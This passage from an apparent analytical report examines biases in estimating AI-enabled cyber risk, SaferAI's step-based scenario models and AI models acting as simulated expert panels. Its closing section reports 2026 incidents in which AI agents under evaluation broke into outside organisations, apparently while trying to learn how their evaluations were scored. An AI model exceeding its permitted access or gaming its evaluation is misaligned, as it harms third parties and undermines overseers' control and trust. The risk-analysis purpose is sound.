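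Adding a motive also makes an event seem more likely. In another experiment, 171 students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling and ranked possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent of the students ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. When it said that he had killed the employee to stop him or her from talking to the police, 50 per cent did. In Gekker and colleagues' reactor scenario, the expert attacks out of personal resentment. This motive helps a tester understand the attacker, but it may also make a reader overestimate the chance of an attack.

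In some of the best-known experiments on this error, people saw both statements side by side and may have taken "a flood" to mean "a flood without an earthquake". That can't explain the results in the table, because each person saw only one version. The effect may still be larger or smaller for AI risk, where analysts usually spend weeks on an estimate instead of ticking a box on a nine-point scale.

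Asking for counts instead of percentages is also an easy way to reduce the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25 per cent did. The share fell to 11 per cent when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. An analyst could ask how many of 1,000 attacks on electricity companies come from employees, and how many of those employees act out of resentment.

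Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to judge probability. Besides the effect of vivid detail, they warned that relying on scenarios can bias estimates towards outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps and against those that can come about in many unlikely ways. An analyst who tells one convincing story about a blackout may therefore overrate that story and underrate the combined chance of all the others.

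### What happens when a list grows or shrinks

Estimates also depend on how many parts of an event its description lists. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, call this unpacking. They found that unpacking an event raises its judged probability and unpacking the alternatives lowers it. When people divide the possibilities into more than two parts and judge each separately, the estimates add up to more than the estimate for the whole. The effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities.

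Suppose one expert puts the chance of a major attack on infrastructure this year at 4 per cent. Other experts each estimate the chance for one sector, such as electricity, water, hospitals or railways, with another covering everything else, and their estimates add up to 9 per cent. Tversky and Koehler's theory predicts a gap like this, but it can't be used to determine which figure is closer to the truth. The first expert may have forgotten about waterworks, or the others may each have overestimated the risk to their own sector.

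A developer could also exploit the effect by describing the dangers of a release in a single phrase and listing every way the release could go well. A regulator who wanted to block the release could do the reverse.

Leaving out possible causes has a different effect. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge diagrams that divide a failure into its possible causes. Their example was a car that fails to start, and the main branches included the ignition system, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Some participants divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among the branches of the full tree, while others did the same with a tree missing three of the main branches. If the missing branches normally accounted for 40 breakdowns, participants with the shorter tree should have added all 40 to "all other problems".

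People didn't adjust their estimates nearly enough for the branches the researchers had left out of the tree. According to the summary of *Fault Trees*, they were "quite insensitive" to the omissions. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same error, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by the missing branches but still didn't fully allow for them.

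A regulator who reads SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios may well make the same mistake and treat them as nearly all of cyber risk. Participants in the car experiment also gave a branch more weight when they saw it split in two. SaferAI has two scenarios for ransomware and two for electricity companies, so a reader could give those dangers more weight than if each had one scenario.

More detail across a whole tree, by contrast, had only a small effect on people's judgements. That makes sense when the shares have to add up to 100, since the branches can't all get larger shares. The result also suggests that a regulator with a list of scenarios should worry more about missing scenarios than about how detailed each entry is.

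### How small errors build up

SaferAI avoids asking for the probability of a whole story by estimating each step of an attack and multiplying the results. This makes it harder to break the rule about added conditions, because multiplying by another probability can never raise the total. But errors multiply too. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success once the previous one has worked. The whole attack then succeeds 10.7 per cent of the time. If an analyst overestimates every step by a tenth and writes 88 per cent, the result is 27.9 per cent, about 2.6 times too high:

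$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

If the estimates for ten steps are each a tenth too low, their product is about 35 per cent of the true figure. If the errors are unrelated but still about a tenth each, they partly cancel out, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4.

In practice the errors may well be related. An expert who overrates ransomware gangs will probably do so at every step. This distorts comparisons less than totals. If the analyst overestimates the damage from an attack by a factor of 2.6 both with and without AI, the ratio between the two is still correct, but the extra damage in dollars is too high by the same factor.

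SaferAI's falsification check provides a real example. The three altered probabilities came from a scenario about a ransomware attack on a small firm.

| Step | Original best guess | Altered value | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the victim's computers | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining an administrator's rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

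The two increases alone would have made the estimated chance of a successful attack about 2.2 times as high. But the reduction in the last step more than cancels them, so the three changes together lower the result by about 40 per cent. Someone who saw only the final figure could easily have accepted it, despite three large errors. This is a good argument for publishing the steps, even if they don't make the total more accurate.

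The check is weaker evidence that reviewers will catch mistakes. Murray and colleagues had warned the expert that some values might be false, which reviewers don't normally expect. Two of his three objections were mild, and he suggested a replacement figure for only one step. The published log covers only the altered steps, so it doesn't show how many genuine estimates he would also have called wrong. The original estimates weren't firm either, since the team had warned that the source material for all three was weak.

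### Separate steps or one direct estimate

SaferAI divides an attack into steps mainly because narrow questions are easier to answer. An expert asked whether a gang could rob a bank's customers must think about passwords, software flaws, staff and fraud checks at once. Murray and colleagues argue that this makes the answer less accurate. Dividing the attack also shows which uncertain number matters most.

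They acknowledge that splitting an estimate into steps can also reduce accuracy. An expert who judges a whole break-in can draw on a general sense of how often such attacks work, including by routes nobody has written down, whereas a model with explicit steps includes only the written routes. Experts may also picture different attacks when they estimate the steps. One might assume that the gang has a stolen password, which makes it easy to get in. Another might assume that it uses a software flaw, which gives it wide access once inside. An analyst who combined the first expert's high estimate for getting in with the second's high estimate for access would describe an attack that neither had in mind.

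Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step once an expert can reasonably estimate it. They also leave a step whole if there are records of how often it succeeds but not of how it succeeds. If police records showed that 5 per cent of break-ins at clinics ended in a ransom payment, guessing the probability of each step in between would probably make the estimate worse.

Some critics would go further and describe everything a new AI model can do to security experts, then ask them directly how much damage it is likely to cause in a year. They argue that experts would consider factors that SaferAI's formula omits. For example, more criminals would take up an attack that became very profitable, companies losing a lot of money would improve their defences, and a government might intervene if the damage became extreme. The critics consider these reactions more important than the exact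 probability of each step.

SaferAI's researchers reply that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to answer and agreed on them more readily. The critics argue that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the steps, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI answers that experts who give different totals may have imagined different attacks. Both explanations are plausible, and an organiser could distinguish them by asking each expert to describe the attacks they had in mind when estimating the total.

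Murray and colleagues at SaferAI also cite older research in which splitting a question led to better estimates, but they accept that this may not apply to models of AI risk. They aren't sure that the benefit of narrow questions survives when they multiply the answers together. They also concede that their models assume the main numbers are independent. The models therefore don't account for the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack as its chance of success rises. They could add such links, but experts would have to estimate how strong each one is.

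The psychological experiments don't show which method is better. Someone who answers a single broad question may forget whole branches, as in the car experiment, or think mainly of one vivid attack, while someone who multiplies ten estimates may repeat the same bias in each. SaferAI would like to check one method against the other, but it hasn't had the time or the money to pay enough security experts. Even a small trial would be useful. If the direct estimate were 50 million dollars and the estimate from separate steps were 400 million, the analysts would have good reason to look for a bias that affects every step, or for a response by defenders that their model leaves out.

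### AI models as estimators

The shortage of experts is also why SaferAI used an AI model to estimate eight of its nine scenarios. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested whether such estimates are reliable. Delphi is a method in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasoning and then revise their answers. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with panels of five simulated ones, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst, all played by the same AI model.

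Nobody can observe the true chance that a certain kind of gang will succeed against a certain kind of firm, so Lorenz and Fritz first gave the panel a question whose answer they could check. They hid one AI agent's score on a set of security tasks and asked the panel to predict it from other agents' scores. They did this with Cybench and BountyBench, the two tests SaferAI uses, and with a third, CyberGym.

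For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the tests, so the panels were apparently using prior information about the agents and not just patterns in the numbers.

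The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Depending on the test, the true score fell within a simulated expert's plausible range in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases. A regulator who treated the top of such a range as the worst case would be wrong too often.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared AI panels with human ones. In an earlier SaferAI study about writing malware, two panels of human experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1 differed from one of those panels by 5 points. In the ransomware scenario, the AI panels were close to the human experts on most probabilities but differed from them on the number of attackers and how often each would attack. SaferAI had found the same weakness in its own AI estimators.

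One large disagreement came from the wording of a question. The briefing stated that 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay hand over 550,000 dollars. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of these figures, 165,000 dollars, although the question was about how much paying victims pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6 per cent of the human median. They found the problem by reading the models' written reasoning, so a regulator should ask for that reasoning as well as the final numbers.

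A panel of five simulated experts also provides much less variety than five people would. Before any discussion, estimates from two personas played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same persona played by two different models differed by 4.8. After discussion, the first gap fell to 0.5 points and the second to 4.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all five of SaferAI's simulated experts, so running the same questions on another company's model would be a cheap and useful check.

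AI models that predict test scores well may not be able to predict crime. An agent's score is usually similar to those of comparable agents, but there may be no comparable case for the number of people who will take up ransomware when AI makes it easier. Lorenz and Fritz accept that their tests can't prove the estimates right. They found that AI and human panels disagreed most where every panel was least certain, and regulators most need help in those cases.

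AI panels do have an advantage when facts change quickly, because an analyst can easily question them again. Lorenz and Fritz repeated an older study of melting ice sheets, and GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11 to 28 per cent when they added observations made after that study. A company could update its cyber scenarios in the same way whenever a better model appears, without calling back nine security experts.

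### Estimating what the list leaves out

Better estimates of each scenario don't make up for missing ones. If the chosen scenarios don't overlap, the total expected damage is their sum plus a remainder:

$$\text{total damage} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k + r_{\text{other}}$$

Damage from scenarios left off the list can't be negative, so the chosen scenarios alone can't overstate total damage. They can overstate the increase that AI causes, because AI could also reduce losses from unlisted attacks, for instance by helping companies fix their software.

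An analyst can start by adding a category for whatever the list leaves out. *Scenarios*, an online guide to measuring cyber risk, recommends an "Other" branch as "a catch-all for failures of the imagination". If an incident falls under "Other", the analyst knows the list needs revising.

SaferAI's models have no such branch, even within a single scenario. The usual tool would be a "leak", a small probability that an attacker succeeds by an unlisted route. Murray and colleagues recognise its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. In the earlier example of an attacker with two ways into a network, an unlisted third way with a 10 per cent chance of working would raise the chance of getting in from 44 to about 50 per cent.

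The car experiment suggests that people who fill in the "Other" line by instinct will make it too small. Past incidents are a better guide. Suppose the scenarios on a year-old list account for 60 per cent of the damage since it was written. If analysts expect those scenarios to cause 300 million dollars of damage next year, a reasonable first estimate of the total is 500 million, which leaves 200 million for "Other". Analysts should compare damage instead of counting incidents, because one unlisted attack could cost more than a hundred listed ones.

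Good–Turing estimation gives a rough figure for the chance that the next incident will be of a kind nobody has recorded. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a database contains 200 attacks and 12 kinds appear only once, the chance is about 6 per cent. The method does not estimate how much damage the new kind of attack would do.

When there are few incidents, two teams can list scenarios separately and compare their lists. If one team lists 20 scenarios, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is $20 \times 15 / 10$, or 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are probably missing. But teams that have read the same papers will tend to miss the same scenarios, which makes their lists look more complete than they are.

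All of these methods work best when the future resembles the past, and AI could make the future different. They also capture rare disasters poorly. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably understates total damage when a few enormous losses account for much of it, and they recommend modelling such losses separately.

### The breaches of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations while developers were still testing the agents. These breaches can be used to check lists of scenarios that researchers had already published.

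METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Meta and Google also had breaches by AI agents under test, and Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, was the testing partner in both cases.

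In scenario terms, the actor is an AI system, the target is an organisation outside the company, and the harm occurs during testing. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers this, because all of their attackers are people. Righetti's lone wolves and the insiders in Gekker and colleagues' infrastructure example don't cover it either.

SaferAI had considered AI attackers but expected such novel scenarios to make up only a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. The breaches came within about a year of that judgement, which shows that an AI attacker was a realistic possibility in that period. The judgement could still be right, because it was about the share of total risk, and ordinary ransomware may have done far more damage. Adding AI systems as a sixth type of actor would increase SaferAI's original grid from 560 combinations to 672, so SaferAI didn't need to leave them out to keep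 the grid manageable.

Other lists had named the danger. Irregular's 2024 matrix has a row for an AI model acting by itself, and the EU's Code requires developers to consider loss of control. OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber ability covers an AI system that attacks without a person directing each step. Writers on the Alignment Forum had long treated the AI system as the main actor. However, Shah's definition of a threat model is about existential catastrophe, a very different scale of harm from a break-in at one company.

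These lists correctly anticipated that an AI could be the actor, but a testing team can't tell from the category "AI autonomy" which outsiders are at risk or when. A threat model such as "loss of control" includes both a break-in during an evaluation and an AI system taking over a country years later. A team could take the category seriously and still prepare only for what might happen after release.

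The breaches also show that scenarios chosen to suit a release decision can miss harm during testing. Such harm appears irrelevant to the decision because it happens beforehand, and a scenario that counts attacks "within twelve months of release" excludes it. But the developer has to decide earlier whether to run the test, and under what restrictions. A scenario for that decision would start on the first day of testing, and its target class would include every organisation that the agent could reach if the restrictions failed.
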